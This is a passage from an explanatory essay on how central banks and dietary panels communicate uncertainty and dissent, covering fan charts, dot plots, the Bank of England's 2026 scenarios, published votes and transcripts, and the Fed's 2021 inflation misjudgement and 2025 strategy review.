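A committee can also skew the fan if it thinks inflation is more likely to be too high than too low. To do this, it joins the upper half of a wide bell curve to the lower half of a narrow one at the central line. If the upper half has a spread of *u* and the lower half a spread of *d*, the chance of an outcome above the line is *u* / (*u* + *d*), and the average outcome is about 0.8 × (*u* − *d*) above it. For example, if the line is at the 2% target, *u* is 2 and *d* is 1, there is a two-in-three chance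 that inflation exceeds 2%, and the average outcome is 2.8%. A reader who looked only at the line would wrongly think the committee expected to hit its target.

Bernanke wanted the Bank to drop fan charts because he thought they had weak conceptual foundations, added little to what the Bank could say more directly, and attracted little public attention. According to Dhami and colleagues, the Bank decided in October 2025 to keep the charts "for now", but to base them only on past forecast errors and describe the balance of risks in words.

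The MPC member Alan Taylor defended the fan chart in his June 2026 speech *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He blamed its poor reputation on mistaken central forecasts and on the Bank's habit of mixing statistics about past errors with ad hoc judgements. He argued that removing the chart would not reduce the uncertainty and would make the forecast look more precise than it is. He also valued the fan for showing when risks were lopsided, which the Bank's current version no longer does. In July the MPC judged that inflation was more likely to exceed the central projection than to fall short of it, but published a fan with no skew, so people who saw the chart without the text would have got the wrong impression of the risks.

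The Bank's compromise is still reasonable, because nobody has a good way to decide how large the skew should be. Stephen Millard (2026) of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research examined his institute's fan charts. He found charts based on past errors useful and thought surveys of uncertainty could help set their width, but he found no convincing method for setting the skew.

Some evidence also suggests that people understand fan charts. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, showed 300 members of the British public and 75 experts several kinds of inflation forecast for imaginary economies. On a seven-point scale, the public rated the fan chart 4.1 for ease of understanding, behind only a plain line at 4.9. About 80% of them could pick out the most likely outcome whichever format they saw. But half of them thought the plain line showed that there was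 little uncertainty, when it contains no information about uncertainty.

In a second experiment, 1,600 people gave their own inflation forecasts, saw a central bank's forecast as either a line or a fan, and then learned how far it had missed. At first, the line kept people's expectations slightly closer to the bank's forecast. After a miss, expectations moved away sharply, especially if inflation had moved further from target, but they moved less among people who had seen the fan. The fan also gave people a more realistic idea of how uncertain inflation is, and a fan that covered 90% of outcomes worked better than one that covered 70%. (Section 12 looks at whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust.)

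These results are evidence against Bernanke's claim that fan charts add little, but not against his complaint that the public ignores them. Participants in at least the first experiment had a caption explaining the bands and could earn a bonus for reading the chart correctly.

### Dot plots and forward guidance

Four times a year, the Fed asks its governors and the heads of all twelve Reserve Banks what policy rate they would consider appropriate at the end of each of the next few years and in the long run. It plots each answer as an anonymous dot. When every seat is filled, each date has 19 dots, including those of officials without a vote.

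Each dot shows the interest rate one FOMC official thinks is right, even if she expects to be outvoted, so it doesn't predict what the committee will do. It isn't a promise either, because she can change her mind at the next meeting. The committee never collectively agrees on the middle dot, though news reports often treat it as the committee's forecast. The officials also base their dots on different expectations for the economy, so two who both write 3% may disagree about almost everything else.

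The spread of the dots shows how far officials disagree, but it is also easy to mistake for a range of likely outcomes. In December 2021, the dots for the end of 2022 ran from 0.4% to 1.1%, but the actual rate was above 4.25%. The officials had agreed closely, and all their dots were too low (section 10 explains why). In the experiment by McMahon and colleagues, many members of the public and some experts thought a dot plot of nine inflation forecasts showed low uncertainty, when it showed only how far the forecasters disagreed. The same mistake is easy to make with the Fed's dots, which show interest rates.

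Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chairman, withheld his own projection in June 2026 and dropped forward guidance, the practice of making public statements about the likely path of the policy rate. In an April 2025 lecture, he had argued that forward guidance has little use in normal times and that officials who publish forecasts can come to feel bound by them. That risk is real, because an official who has told the public to expect two rate cuts will look inconsistent if she then votes for a rise, even when the news justifies it.

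The main counterargument is that investors will guess the Fed's intentions anyway, and will guess worse with less information. Taylor made a similar point about the Bank of England that month, warning that if a central bank offers no central view, markets and commentators will supply one. In May 2025 Bernanke had proposed that the Fed publish more, including alternative scenarios.

Withholding a single dot makes little practical difference. Nobody could have identified Warsh's dot with certainty, and the median of 18 dots is usually close to the median of 19. Dropping guidance matters more, because it can move long-term borrowing costs.

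The Bank of England's experience suggests that people will look for guidance even when a central bank doesn't mean to give any. The Bank's forecasts take the path of the policy rate from market prices, so when forecast inflation ends up below 2%, investors conclude that the MPC thinks the market's path is too high. Taylor described this as forward guidance in practice, and complained that it had pressured the committee to adjust its forecasts to send the right signal. He would rather the Bank used a path from its own models, as Sweden's Riksbank does.

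### Three scenarios in place of a forecast

In February 2026 the Bank of England expected inflation to be back at about 2% by the summer. Then the war with Iran began, and nobody knew how long energy prices would stay high. On 30 April the Bank published three scenarios and didn't call any of them central.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price per barrel: peak, then mid-2029 | $108, $72 | $108, $81 | $130, $92 |
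| Gas price per therm: peak, then mid-2029 | 114p, about 60p | 114p, 86p | 211p, 104p |
| Second-round effects on wages and prices | none, because households save more and demand is weak | modest | strong and lasting |
| Peak inflation | 3.6%, end of 2026 | 3.7%, end of 2026 | 6.2%, early 2027 |
| Inflation in mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

All three assume that the policy rate follows the path that markets expected in April, with a peak of 4.2% in 2027.

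Because it used scenarios, the MPC did not have to agree on a path for oil prices that none of its members could defend. Members could explain in the minutes how they were weighing the scenarios without first negotiating a shared forecast. The scenarios also showed how much policy might have to change. When the staff let the policy rate respond to Scenario C, the rate rose to about 5.25% by early 2027.

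But the Bank attached no probabilities to the three scenarios. Pepperstone, a broker, complained in its *April 2026 BoE Review* (2026) that with peak inflation anywhere between 3.6% and 6.2%, the MPC had given no signal. That is too harsh, since A and B are almost the same for the first year, but the missing probabilities matter. Someone who weighted the scenarios equally would expect inflation of 3.9% in mid-2027, while someone who gave C a 5% chance and split the rest equally between A and B would expect 3.2%. Taylor later disclosed that the staff had put energy prices in C at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets implied, which would have been useful to know in April.

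People may also assume that the middle scenario is the most likely. Taylor credits this point to Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member. In his speech, Taylor added Scenario T, the forecast that the Bank's usual assumptions would have produced. It combined Scenario A's energy prices with the usual judgement about second-round effects, and it lay between Scenarios A and B.

Journalists had trouble reporting the scenarios' assumptions. Kelso (2026), in *Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead*, opened with inflation of 6.2% and interest rates of 5.25%, and then explained that these weren't forecasts. But inflation reaches 6.2% only if the policy rate follows the lower market path, and raising the rate to 5.25% would reduce that peak. Kelso also wrote that oil would stay above $130 a barrel, which is its highest price in the scenario. In a summary for Reuters, Milliken (2026)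 wrote that households in Scenario A would put spending first, when the Bank had assumed they would put saving first. That was probably a slip, but it reverses the reason inflation stays low. Readers need a scenario's assumptions to understand it, but these are easily lost in a short news story.

The Bank made energy prices and second-round effects worse together from scenario A to scenario C, so readers couldn't separate their effects on inflation. Taylor filled in the six missing combinations. Over the first year, inflation depended almost entirely on energy prices. Stronger second-round effects made a visible difference only in the second and third years, so a committee that waits to see which scenario it is in may learn too late to respond.

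In July the Bank of England brought back a central projection and published a milder and an adverse scenario beside it. Inflation for the third quarter of 2027 was 2.4% in the milder scenario, 2.6% in the central projection and 4.1% in the adverse scenario. The scenarios showed the upward risk that the fan chart left out, but still without probabilities. *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Millard, 2026) recommends a similar approach, with scenarios for distinct risks around a central forecast and fan charts for general uncertainty.

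The July range soon proved too narrow. In November the Bank of England's central projection had inflation reaching about 5% in the second quarter of 2027, higher than the 4.5% peak in July's adverse scenario for the same quarter. The Bank had said in July that a higher peak was possible but less likely. April's wider set of scenarios, with 3.2% in B and 5.6% in C, would have covered the new projection. The November report uses a wider range than July's, pairing the central projection with one scenario in which energy prices rise further and another in which demand weakens so much that no second-round effects appear.

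There is much less evidence about how people read scenarios than about how they read fan charts. McMahon and colleagues didn't test scenarios, and *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* reports that researchers know little about how people combine competing forecasts.

### Evidence grades in dietary advice

The Advisory Committee for the Dietary Guidelines has a simpler way to express doubt. It grades the conclusions of its systematic reviews according to how consistent, precise and unbiased the studies are, how directly they address the question, and how widely their results apply. The grades amount to predictions about whether the conclusion will last:

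- **strong:** new evidence is unlikely to change the conclusion;
- **moderate:** new evidence may change it;
- **limited:** new evidence is likely to change it;
- **grade not assignable:** the evidence is too scarce or too poor for any conclusion.

A grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so the evidence that a food has a small effect on health can still be strong. In its 2024 report, the committee graded the evidence linking healthy overall diets to less cardiovascular disease in adults as strong, and the evidence linking ultra-processed food to body fat as limited.

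Some of these grades used to reach the public. In the 2015–2020 edition of the Dietary Guidelines, HHS and USDA cited "strong evidence" linking diets with less meat to less cardiovascular disease, and "moderate evidence" for a link with obesity and some cancers. The nine-page 2026 edition contains no grades. Its advice to avoid highly processed foods is as firm as its advice to eat vegetables. Its call for more research on fats, quoted in section 1, is a rare admission of doubt.

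The departments had rejected much of the committee's report and commissioned their own reviews, so they had no duty to print its grades. Leaving grades out also makes a short guide easier to use, and someone choosing lunch may not need them. But the officials who turn the advice into standards for school meals need the grades so they can avoid signing long contracts or refitting kitchens for a rule that rests on limited evidence and that the next edition may well reverse.

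## Does it help to publish experts' dissent?

Evidence grades, which the 2026 Dietary Guidelines left out, show how strong the evidence is, but not whether the experts agreed about what to do. Three large central banks take different approaches to publishing disagreement.

| | Bank of England (MPC) | Federal Reserve (FOMC) | European Central Bank (ECB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | named, the same day | named, the same day | not published |
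| Reasons | a short statement from every member, the same day | a line on each dissenter the same day; minutes without names three weeks later | an account without names, four weeks later |
| Transcripts | decision meeting only, after eight years | whole meeting, after five years | none; full minutes after 30 years |

Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee answer individually for their votes, so outsiders need to know how each member voted. American law requires the Federal Reserve to record its policy votes and the reasons for them, and to report both to Congress. By custom, though, members of the Fed's Open Market Committee support the chair's proposal unless they object strongly, so a dissent attracts more notice at the Fed than at the Bank of England.

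The ECB's Governing Council consists of six executives and the heads of the euro area's national central banks, who are supposed to act for the whole area. If their votes were public, governments and newspapers at home could attack them for ignoring the national interest. As it is, outsiders learn of a dissent only if the dissenter chooses to reveal it, as Robert Holzmann, the head of Austria's central bank, did after opposing a rate cut in June 2024.

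### What a vote count leaves out

In November 2025 the MPC voted 5–4 to hold its policy rate at 4%, and Reuters noted that the Bank of England was setting out each member's views for the first time. According to the Bank's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), four of the five who voted to hold were worried that inflation would persist. The fifth, Andrew Bailey, found the arguments for higher inflation less convincing than those for lower inflation. He expected to cut the rate but wanted more than one month of good data first. Tim Davis, an analyst at MNI Market News, concluded in *BoE Review* (2025) that Bailey was the only member who didn't think the decision was clear-cut. In December Bailey voted for a cut, and the MPC lowered the rate to 3.75%, again by 5–4.

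The statements also show members drawing opposite conclusions from the fact that British households were saving an unusually large share of their income. Sarah Breeden, Dave Ramsden and Alan Taylor thought this might continue and weaken demand, which supported a cut. Catherine Mann thought people were saving because inflation had eroded their wealth and they feared it would again, so she wanted to stay firm against inflation. Evidence about why people save might settle this disagreement, although better figures on how much they save wouldn't.

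Members who vote the same way may do so for different reasons. Ramsden put weight on the Bank's central projection and voted for a cut, while Taylor rejected the projection and voted for the same cut. Three months earlier, four members had wanted to hold the rate, four had wanted a cut of 0.25 points and Taylor had wanted 0.5. No option had a majority, so the committee voted again. In *Why has the Bank of England cut rates?*, the BBC's Faisal Islam called this second vote unprecedented. Taylor accepted the smaller cut, and the published result was 5–4.

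The Bank of England held its rate at 3.75% by another 5–4 vote in February 2026, then by 8–1 in April, 7–2 in June and 6–3 in July and September. In November, eight of the nine members voted to raise it to 4%, up from three in September, as Popowicz noted in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* (2026). The dissenter, Mann, wanted a larger rise, to 4.25%.

The July statements in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026) had already shown what might move members, so the six apparent changes of mind were less sudden than the vote counts alone suggest. All nine members agreed that there was little evidence of second-round effects so far. Clare Lombardelli called their absence "informative but not conclusive". Swati Dhingra expected to learn more about 2027 pay deals late in the year and thought there would still be time to act. Ramsden said he might support a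 rise if the risks from abroad materialised. On the other side, Megan Greene and Mann cited research that it is less harmful to assume strong second-round effects and correct the mistake later than to do the reverse. So the members mostly disagreed about how harmful it would be to wait, and energy prices then kept rising.

The number of dissenting votes is also a poor guide to how uncertain the members are. In *Uncertainty and voting in monetary policy committees*, Firrell and Reinold (2021) found that MPC members disagreed about as much, and cast about as many dissenting votes, in very uncertain periods as in calmer ones. When data become less reliable, a sensible member gives less weight to her own reading of them, so nine very uncertain members may still vote alike.

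### Do split votes predict the next decision?

Investors want to know whether a minority will soon become a majority. The usual measure of a split is the average rate that members voted for minus the rate the committee set. In November 2025 the vote was 5–4, the average was about 3.89% and the policy rate was 4%, giving −0.11, which pointed towards a cut. The vote was 5–4 again in December, but the measure was +0.11 because the four dissenters wanted a higher rate.

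Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, found that this measure helped predict later changes in the British policy rate, even after she allowed for what money markets already expected. Investors also seemed to learn from the published votes and adjust their expectations.

Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*, found the same for Britain, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Sweden. In a simpler check, they looked at cases where at least a quarter of a committee dissented from a decision to leave the rate unchanged. The committee moved the rate in the dissenters' direction at its next meeting 54% of the time in Britain and 80% in Sweden. Even the British figure is well above what chance would produce, because central banks leave rates unchanged at most meetings.

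By that test, the dissents of November 2025 and September 2026 gave the right signal. The February 2026 dissents gave the wrong one, because the dissenters wanted a cut and the war with Iran intervened. The July dissenters were one meeting early.

A split vote can predict the next one even if the minority is wrong about the economy. If a committee moves slowly, its most impatient members will usually vote for a change before the majority does, whether or not that is wise. *Decade of dissent* offers some evidence that dissents are more than habit. It found that in the MPC's first ten years, forecast inflation had a pronounced effect on dissent and career experience had almost none, though individual members also had lasting tendencies of their own.

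Knowing who cast each vote matters little for prediction. From 2000 to 2007 the Czech central bank published how its board had split without saying who voted which way, and the splits were still informative. Horváth and colleagues therefore suggest publishing at least the split where naming voters raises serious concerns. The ECB could do this without exposing individual governors, but it would also need to give the direction of the dissents, because opposing dissents can nearly cancel out. In December 2025, for example, the FOMC voted 9–3 to cut its rate. Stephen Miran wanted a bigger cut, but Austan Goolsbee and Jeffrey Schmid wanted none, so the average vote was only 0.02 percentage points above the rate the committee chose.

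### What happened when the Fed's debates became public

Publishing a vote is less intrusive than publishing everything people said before it. FOMC members knew that staff taped their meetings to help prepare the minutes, but they thought the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish these and all future transcripts with a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that people wouldn't test half-formed ideas if the public would later read them, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

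Hansen, McMahon and Prat used the change as a natural experiment in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2017). Economic theory suggests that people who care about their reputations may respond in two opposite ways. They may prepare better because outsiders will judge them (discipline), or, if they are unsure of their own ability, they may avoid being the only one to make a mistake (conformity). Both effects should be stronger for newcomers, because outsiders have already formed opinions of the veterans.

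Hansen and colleagues counted words and numbers in the transcripts and used a program that sorts text into topics. After 1993 the meetings became more scripted and more quantitative, with less back-and-forth. The economy also changed, which could also explain the shift, so the researchers compared how newcomers' behaviour changed with how veterans' did. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally.

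They found both effects, in different parts of the meeting. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers used more numbers and covered more topics than before, relative to veterans. In the discussion of policy, which is more spontaneous, newcomers interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

To compare the effects of discipline and conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by whether other members took up a speaker's topics. Newcomers became more influential, particularly with Greenspan, so the researchers think discipline was at least as important as conformity. This interpretation is reasonable, but a colleague may take up a topic without learning anything useful, and nobody measured whether interest rates were set any better.

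The study also doesn't test whether publishing votes helps, since the Fed already published them before 1993. It is more relevant to how much of the debate to record. Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chairman, reviewed the Bank of England's practice in 2014 and recommended publishing transcripts of the meeting where MPC members explain their decisions, but not of the freer discussion beforehand. The Bank agreed. This arrangement should keep much of the discipline while leaving members some room to be wrong in private.

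### The senators who wanted to print the controversy

Dietary advice has no regular equivalent of the MPC's dissenting votes, but the second edition of the 1977 *Dietary Goals* came close. Senators Charles Percy, Richard Schweiker and Edward Zorinsky signed a supplemental foreword to the report of their own Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs. They supported dietary guidance and praised moderation, exercise and a healthy weight. They objected on three points:

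- **Cholesterol.** They thought science couldn't justify a fixed limit for everyone. Canada's health department had dropped its own support for restricting cholesterol that October, and a British committee had reached a similar view in 1974.
- **Benefit.** They thought nobody could yet say with any certainty that the recommended diet would prevent or delay heart disease.
- **Food data.** The committee had estimated what Americans ate from the food that disappeared from the supply. That counts fat that cooks trim off, pour away or leave in the pan. If people ate everything except a tenth of the fat, for example, its true share of calories would be 37.5% when the data showed 40%.

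They wanted the pages listing the goals to state in bold print that the value of dietary change was still controversial. They pointed out that few people would read the committee's 869-page volume of supplemental views.

The food-data objection was specific and useful, and Senator Robert Dole raised it too in a separate, friendlier foreword. The cholesterol objection also looks better now, because the government dropped its 300-milligram limit in the 2015–2020 Dietary Guidelines. But published dissent can mislead people as much as a false consensus if readers can't tell how many experts share it. The senators twice presented the argument about heart disease by quoting a supporter against an opponent. A reader would think that scientists were evenly divided, when more than nine in ten of the researchers in Kaare Norum's survey (section 2) thought enough was known to recommend a moderate change.

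### Eleven votes to three on red meat

A later panel did publish its vote counts. NutriRECS, an international group of researchers led by Bradley Johnston, issued advice on meat in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2019. Its 14 panel members, three of them members of the public, voted 11–3 to recommend that adults keep eating as much red meat as they already did, and voted the same way on processed meat. The panel called both recommendations weak and the evidence low in certainty. The three dissenters wanted a weak recommendation to eat less.

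The panel used GRADE, a system for rating evidence that normally starts observational studies at "low" because the groups they compare, such as people who eat more or less meat, also differ in other ways. It judged that any benefit from eating less meat was very small and that most meat eaters wouldn't want to change their diet for it. It deliberately did not consider environmental effects or animal welfare.

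Before publication, Walter Willett and Frank Hu of Harvard were among the scientists who asked the journal to hold back the papers. Critics objected that the panel was applying a standard meant for drug trials. Hegsted's side had made a similar complaint in 1980. The *New York Times* then reported that Johnston hadn't disclosed an earlier study of sugar guidelines, paid for by a group with food industry backing. He replied that the money had come before the three years his disclosure form covered.

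The critics had a fair point about the message, because "continue" sounds reassuring even when a panel labels its advice "weak". But the split added little to the anger, most of which was directed at the majority. A unanimous panel would probably have provoked more. Publishing the vote at least let readers know that three panel members had looked at the same evidence and preferred the opposite advice.

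### Why a vote on evidence needs more explanation

A central bank committee has to set a policy rate, so it makes sense to let a majority choose. Its members' disagreement can be measured in percentage points, and dissenters get another vote within about two months. A dietary panel can't settle whether meat causes cancer by majority vote, and its dissenters may never get to vote again.

A vote on advice also doesn't show whether members disagree about how strong the evidence is or about how strong it must be to justify the advice, a distinction described in section 2. A panel would vote 11–3 against advising people to eat less meat if everyone saw a 60% chance that it would help, but 11 members wanted at least 70% and three were content with 50%. The vote would be the same if everyone required 50%, but 11 put the chance at 40% and three at 60%. MPC votes have the same ambiguity, but the members'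 statements now remove some of it.

Dietary panels could do something similar by publishing each member's estimate of the benefit separately from the vote on what to recommend. The 1979 panel described in section 2 did part of this by scoring the evidence.

Food companies would probably quote the lowest score, which is the main objection to publishing dissent. But beef and egg producers in 1977 didn't need an official minority to quote, because Ahrens and the American Medical Association were objecting in public. Publishing the spread of scores would at least let a journalist check whether the scientist a company quotes is one of six or one of a hundred. The risk that dissent makes the advice less clear is harder to judge. Research on central banks is little help, because investors have a financial reason to study a split vote that people choosing lunch lack. A panel could give the public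 one plain recommendation and put the scores and reasons in the technical report, where the people who write school meal standards would find them.

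## How did the Federal Reserve misjudge the 2021 inflation and revise its strategy?

Publishing votes doesn't help when every member of a committee makes the same mistake, as the FOMC's members did in 2021. They voted unanimously at every meeting that year to keep the policy rate at 0–0.25%, while American inflation rose from about 1.5% to nearly 6%, and didn't raise the rate until March 2022. The committee's strategy at the time dated from August 2020, when officials worried that inflation would stay too low.

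### A strategy built on the 2010s

The Fed kept its policy rate near zero for seven years after the financial crisis. It began raising the rate in December 2015, when inflation was still below 2%, because unemployment had fallen to 5% and officials thought inflation would pick up if unemployment fell much further. By July 2019 unemployment had reached 3.7% but inflation was still below 2%, and the Fed started cutting the rate.

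Eggertsson and former Fed vice-chairman Donald Kohn (2023) write in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* that many officials concluded the rate rises had been a mistake that kept people out of work. Officials also came to believe that low unemployment hardly affects inflation. One widely cited study estimated that inflation rises by only 0.34 percentage points when unemployment falls by one point. And since r* seemed to have fallen for good, they expected the policy rate to hit zero often, leaving the Fed little room to fight recessions.

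The FOMC therefore made two main changes. After a period of inflation below 2%, it would aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time", so that inflation averaged 2%. For example, four years at 1.5% could be followed by four years at 2.5%, but the FOMC specified neither the period nor the size of the overshoot. It also didn't promise to follow inflation above 2% with a period below it.

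The second change was to respond only to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, rather than to "deviations" in either direction as the FOMC had before. This tends to raise inflation, even if the committee doesn't want it to. Suppose unemployment is equally likely to end up one point above or below the committee's aim. If the committee dislikes both misses equally, it should aim for the normal rate, but if it dislikes only high unemployment, it should aim lower. Suppose also that each point of unemployment below normal raises inflation by 0.34 points, and that the committee gives equal weight to squared misses on unemployment and inflation. Its best aim is then about 0.8 points below normal, and inflation averages about 0.3 points above target. If each point actually raises inflation by 1 point, the same aim adds about 0.8 points to inflation.

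In September 2020 the FOMC turned the strategy into forward guidance, saying it would keep its rate near zero until employment reached its maximum and inflation reached 2% and was on track to exceed that level for some time. Robert Kaplan, the head of the Dallas Reserve Bank, dissented because he wanted more flexibility.

### Why Powell expected inflation to fade

Inflation was 4.2% in the year to July 2021, and core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 3.6%. In his August speech *Monetary Policy in the Time of COVID*, Jerome Powell (2021), then the Fed's chairman, gave five reasons to think this inflation was temporary.

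1. The rise was narrow. Durable goods such as cars and furniture contributed about 1 point and energy another 0.8. A few tenths came from hotel rooms and air tickets returning to normal prices. That left about 2%.
2. Some of the steepest increases were already slowing. Used car prices had stabilised, and durable goods had become cheaper by 1.9% a year on average over the 25 years before the pandemic.
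3. Wages were rising at a pace consistent with 2% inflation.
4. Households, investors and forecasters still expected inflation of about 2% in the long run.
5. Technology, globalisation and perhaps ageing populations had held inflation down around the world for decades and were unlikely to have stopped suddenly.

Powell also explained why raising interest rates in response to temporary inflation would do harm. Because rate increases take time to work, the effect would mostly come after the inflation had passed, and the country still had 6 million fewer jobs than before the pandemic. But he warned that in the 1970s inflation had stayed high after energy and food prices settled, and said he would worry if price increases became more widespread.

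In December the Fed's staff told the FOMC that inflation was "high, broad, and stubborn". By January 2022 wages were rising rapidly too, so Powell's first three reasons had failed within five months. The fourth held up well, but the fifth was always the weakest, because a long record of low inflation is a poor guide to an economy reopening after a pandemic.

Unlike most forecasters, Powell had said what evidence would worry him, and in November 2021 he stopped calling inflation "transitory". But the Fed did not raise its interest rate until March 2022.

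### Forecasts, outcomes and rate rises

The table gives the median projections of FOMC members and the other Reserve Bank presidents. Inflation is measured from the last quarter of one year to the last quarter of the next.

| Projection made in | Inflation in 2021 | Inflation in 2022 | Inflation in 2023 | Policy rate, end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
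| December 2021 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| March 2022 | – | 4.3% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| June 2022 | – | 5.2% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| December 2022 | – | 5.6% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| **Outcome** | nearly 6% | nearly 6% | 2.8% | 4.4% |

The December 2021 row shows why every dot in section 8 was too low. Officials expected inflation to halve in 2022 with a policy rate of only 0.9%, or about −1.7% after subtracting the inflation they expected. They must have thought most of the inflation would go away on its own.

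The FOMC raised its rate by 0.25 percentage points in March 2022, 0.5 in May, 0.75 each in June, July, September and November, and 0.5 in December. Four more increases of 0.25 points, in February, March, May and July 2023, brought the rate to 5.25–5.5%.

In *Forecasting inflation during the pandemic*, Gourio and Sarma found that households and professional forecasters, like the FOMC, made large forecasting errors in 2020–24, on average about three times as large as before the pandemic.

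### What the Fed's staff got wrong

The Fed's own economists prepare separate forecasts for the FOMC. *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019* (Peneva, Rudd and Villar, 2025) reviews these forecasts. In March 2021 the staff expected core inflation of 2.2% that year. They raised the forecast to 3.1% in July and 4.0% in October, but the actual rate was 4.6%. For 2022 they forecast 2.8% in January and 3.8% in March, both well below the actual rate.

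The Fed's staff expected a boom in 2021 but didn't think it would produce much inflation. In March they forecast growth of 6.5% for the year, higher than the 5.7% that followed, and expected unemployment to fall below 3% by the end of 2022. Peneva and colleagues put the actual figures for unemployment, import prices and energy prices into a model fitted to pre-pandemic data, and it predicted only a small part of the rise in inflation. The Bank of England could attribute about half of its 2022 error to energy prices, but the Fed's staff would have been badly wrong even with perfect information about energy.

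So the model was at fault, or the staff had left something important out of it. They name several candidates:

- shortages of parts and workers, which the model didn't include;
- a poor measure of how hard it was to hire;
- a stronger effect of low unemployment once the economy was very tight;
- firms passing on higher costs faster than usual.

Studies that attribute the 2021 inflation to several causes can't establish how much each contributed, because the pandemic happened only once. Studies that emphasise a single cause have the same difficulty, since they may attribute to it the effects of whatever else was unusual in 2021.

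### Supply, demand and the labour market

Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard made the best-known attempt to separate the causes in their 2023 paper *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* They estimated how wages, prices and expectations of inflation affect one another, then used those estimates to trace the effect of each shock. They found that most of the early surge came from shocks to prices for a given level of wages, mainly energy, food and shortages of particular goods. The tight labour market contributed little at first, but its share grew, and they expected its effects to last longer.

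Supply shortages and strong demand both raised prices. A shortage of computer chips limited car production, but Americans were also spending about 20% more on durable goods than before the pandemic, partly with money from the government. Congress had passed relief packages of $1.72 trillion in March 2020 and $1.92 trillion a year later. With ordinary demand, the same chip shortage would have raised car prices less. Bernanke and Blanchard also attribute part of the rise in commodity prices to strong demand.

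Other economists attribute more of the inflation to the labour market. In *Understanding US Inflation during the COVID-19 Era*, Ball, Leigh and Mishra (2022) attribute the rise in core inflation to labour market tightness, measured by vacancies per unemployed worker, and to earlier price shocks spreading to other goods. In *It's Baaack*, Benigno and Eggertsson use the same measure and argue that inflation responds much more strongly to tightness once workers become very scarce.

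Vacancies signalled a tight labour market earlier than unemployment did. In September 2021 unemployment was 4.8%, which didn't look alarming, but there were already slightly more vacancies per unemployed worker than before the pandemic. The Fed's staff had expected people who left work to return by the end of 2022, but many didn't. Still, using vacancies in the staff's model would have raised its inflation forecast by only 0.15 percentage points for 2021 and 0.45 for 2022. The labour market could have had a large effect only if inflation had become more sensitive to labour shortages, which is plausible but hard to distinguish from a run of supply shocks.

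### How much did the strategy delay the Fed?

Eggertsson and Kohn argue that the 2020 strategy delayed the Fed's response to inflation and that the September 2020 guidance made the delay worse, though they don't estimate how much inflation the strategy caused. Taken literally, the guidance required the FOMC to keep its rate near zero however high inflation went, as long as employment was below its maximum. The committee had included an escape clause but never used it. It also interpreted maximum employment generously, so the condition took longer to meet.

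The Fed also wanted to finish buying bonds before it raised its rate. It was buying $120 billion of bonds a month in August 2021, according to Axios' *The harm the Fed wants to avoid* (2021), and had said it would continue until it saw "substantial further progress" towards its goals. It had also promised plenty of notice before slowing down. In November it began to reduce purchases by $15 billion a month, a pace that would have ended them in mid-2022. In December it doubled the pace, and the purchases ended in March 2022. So the Fed was still buying bonds to stimulate the economy when inflation was above 6%.

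The argument is convincing about the delay but supports only a modest effect on inflation. A first rate increase in September 2021 would have had most of its effect from late 2022, after inflation had peaked. Investors also expected the increases, and two-year government bond yields rose by about 1.5 percentage points between September and March. Prices surged in most other countries as well. The European Central Bank had not promised to make up for low inflation, yet it raised its rate later than the Fed. Eggertsson and Kohn accept that an earlier response would only have "shaved something off".

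The Fed's guidance looks harder to defend than its strategy. In 2021 the Fed had a reasonable case for waiting to raise rates, because a central bank at zero can raise its rate quickly if inflation persists but can't cut if it has tightened too soon. That case depends on being able to raise rates promptly, so the Fed gave up part of the advantage of waiting when it promised to meet several conditions first, in a fixed order.

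### Inflation fell without a recession

Powell's main defence is that inflation came close to target "without the painful rise in unemployment" of earlier episodes. In Powell (2025), *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, he credits this to the rate rises and the recovery of supply. Unemployment later rose by almost a percentage point, but in July 2025 it was still only 4.2%, whereas it had reached almost 11% under Paul Volcker. Inflation in July 2025 was 2.6%.

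This answers critics who said the late start had made a deep recession unavoidable. It also partly supports the original diagnosis, since some of the inflation faded as supply recovered. And it suggests that people trusted the 2% target, because otherwise the Fed would probably have needed much more unemployment to control wages and prices.

The delay may still have done harm. Prices rose by about 15% over 2021–23, when inflation of 2% a year would have meant about 6%, and they didn't come back down when inflation fell. People whose pay hadn't kept up were poorer. Inflation was still above target more than four years later. Eggertsson and Kohn also think that if the Fed had started raising interest rates earlier, it could have raised them less, with less danger to the financial system. Several American banks failed in spring 2023 after higher rates cut the value of their bonds.

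The Fed was also lucky in some respects. If inflation responds steeply to a very tight labour market, as Benigno and Eggertsson argue, a small loosening of that market lowers inflation a lot. The same steep response that surprised the Fed in 2021 would therefore have helped it in 2023, which officials hadn't planned on.

### What the Fed rewrote in 2025

The FOMC published a new statement of its strategy on 22 August 2025.

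| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rates near zero | likely to limit the Fed more often than in the past | no longer a defining feature; the strategy should work "across a broad range of economic conditions" |
| Inflation | should average 2%, with a moderate overshoot after a period below | 2% target, no deliberate overshoot |
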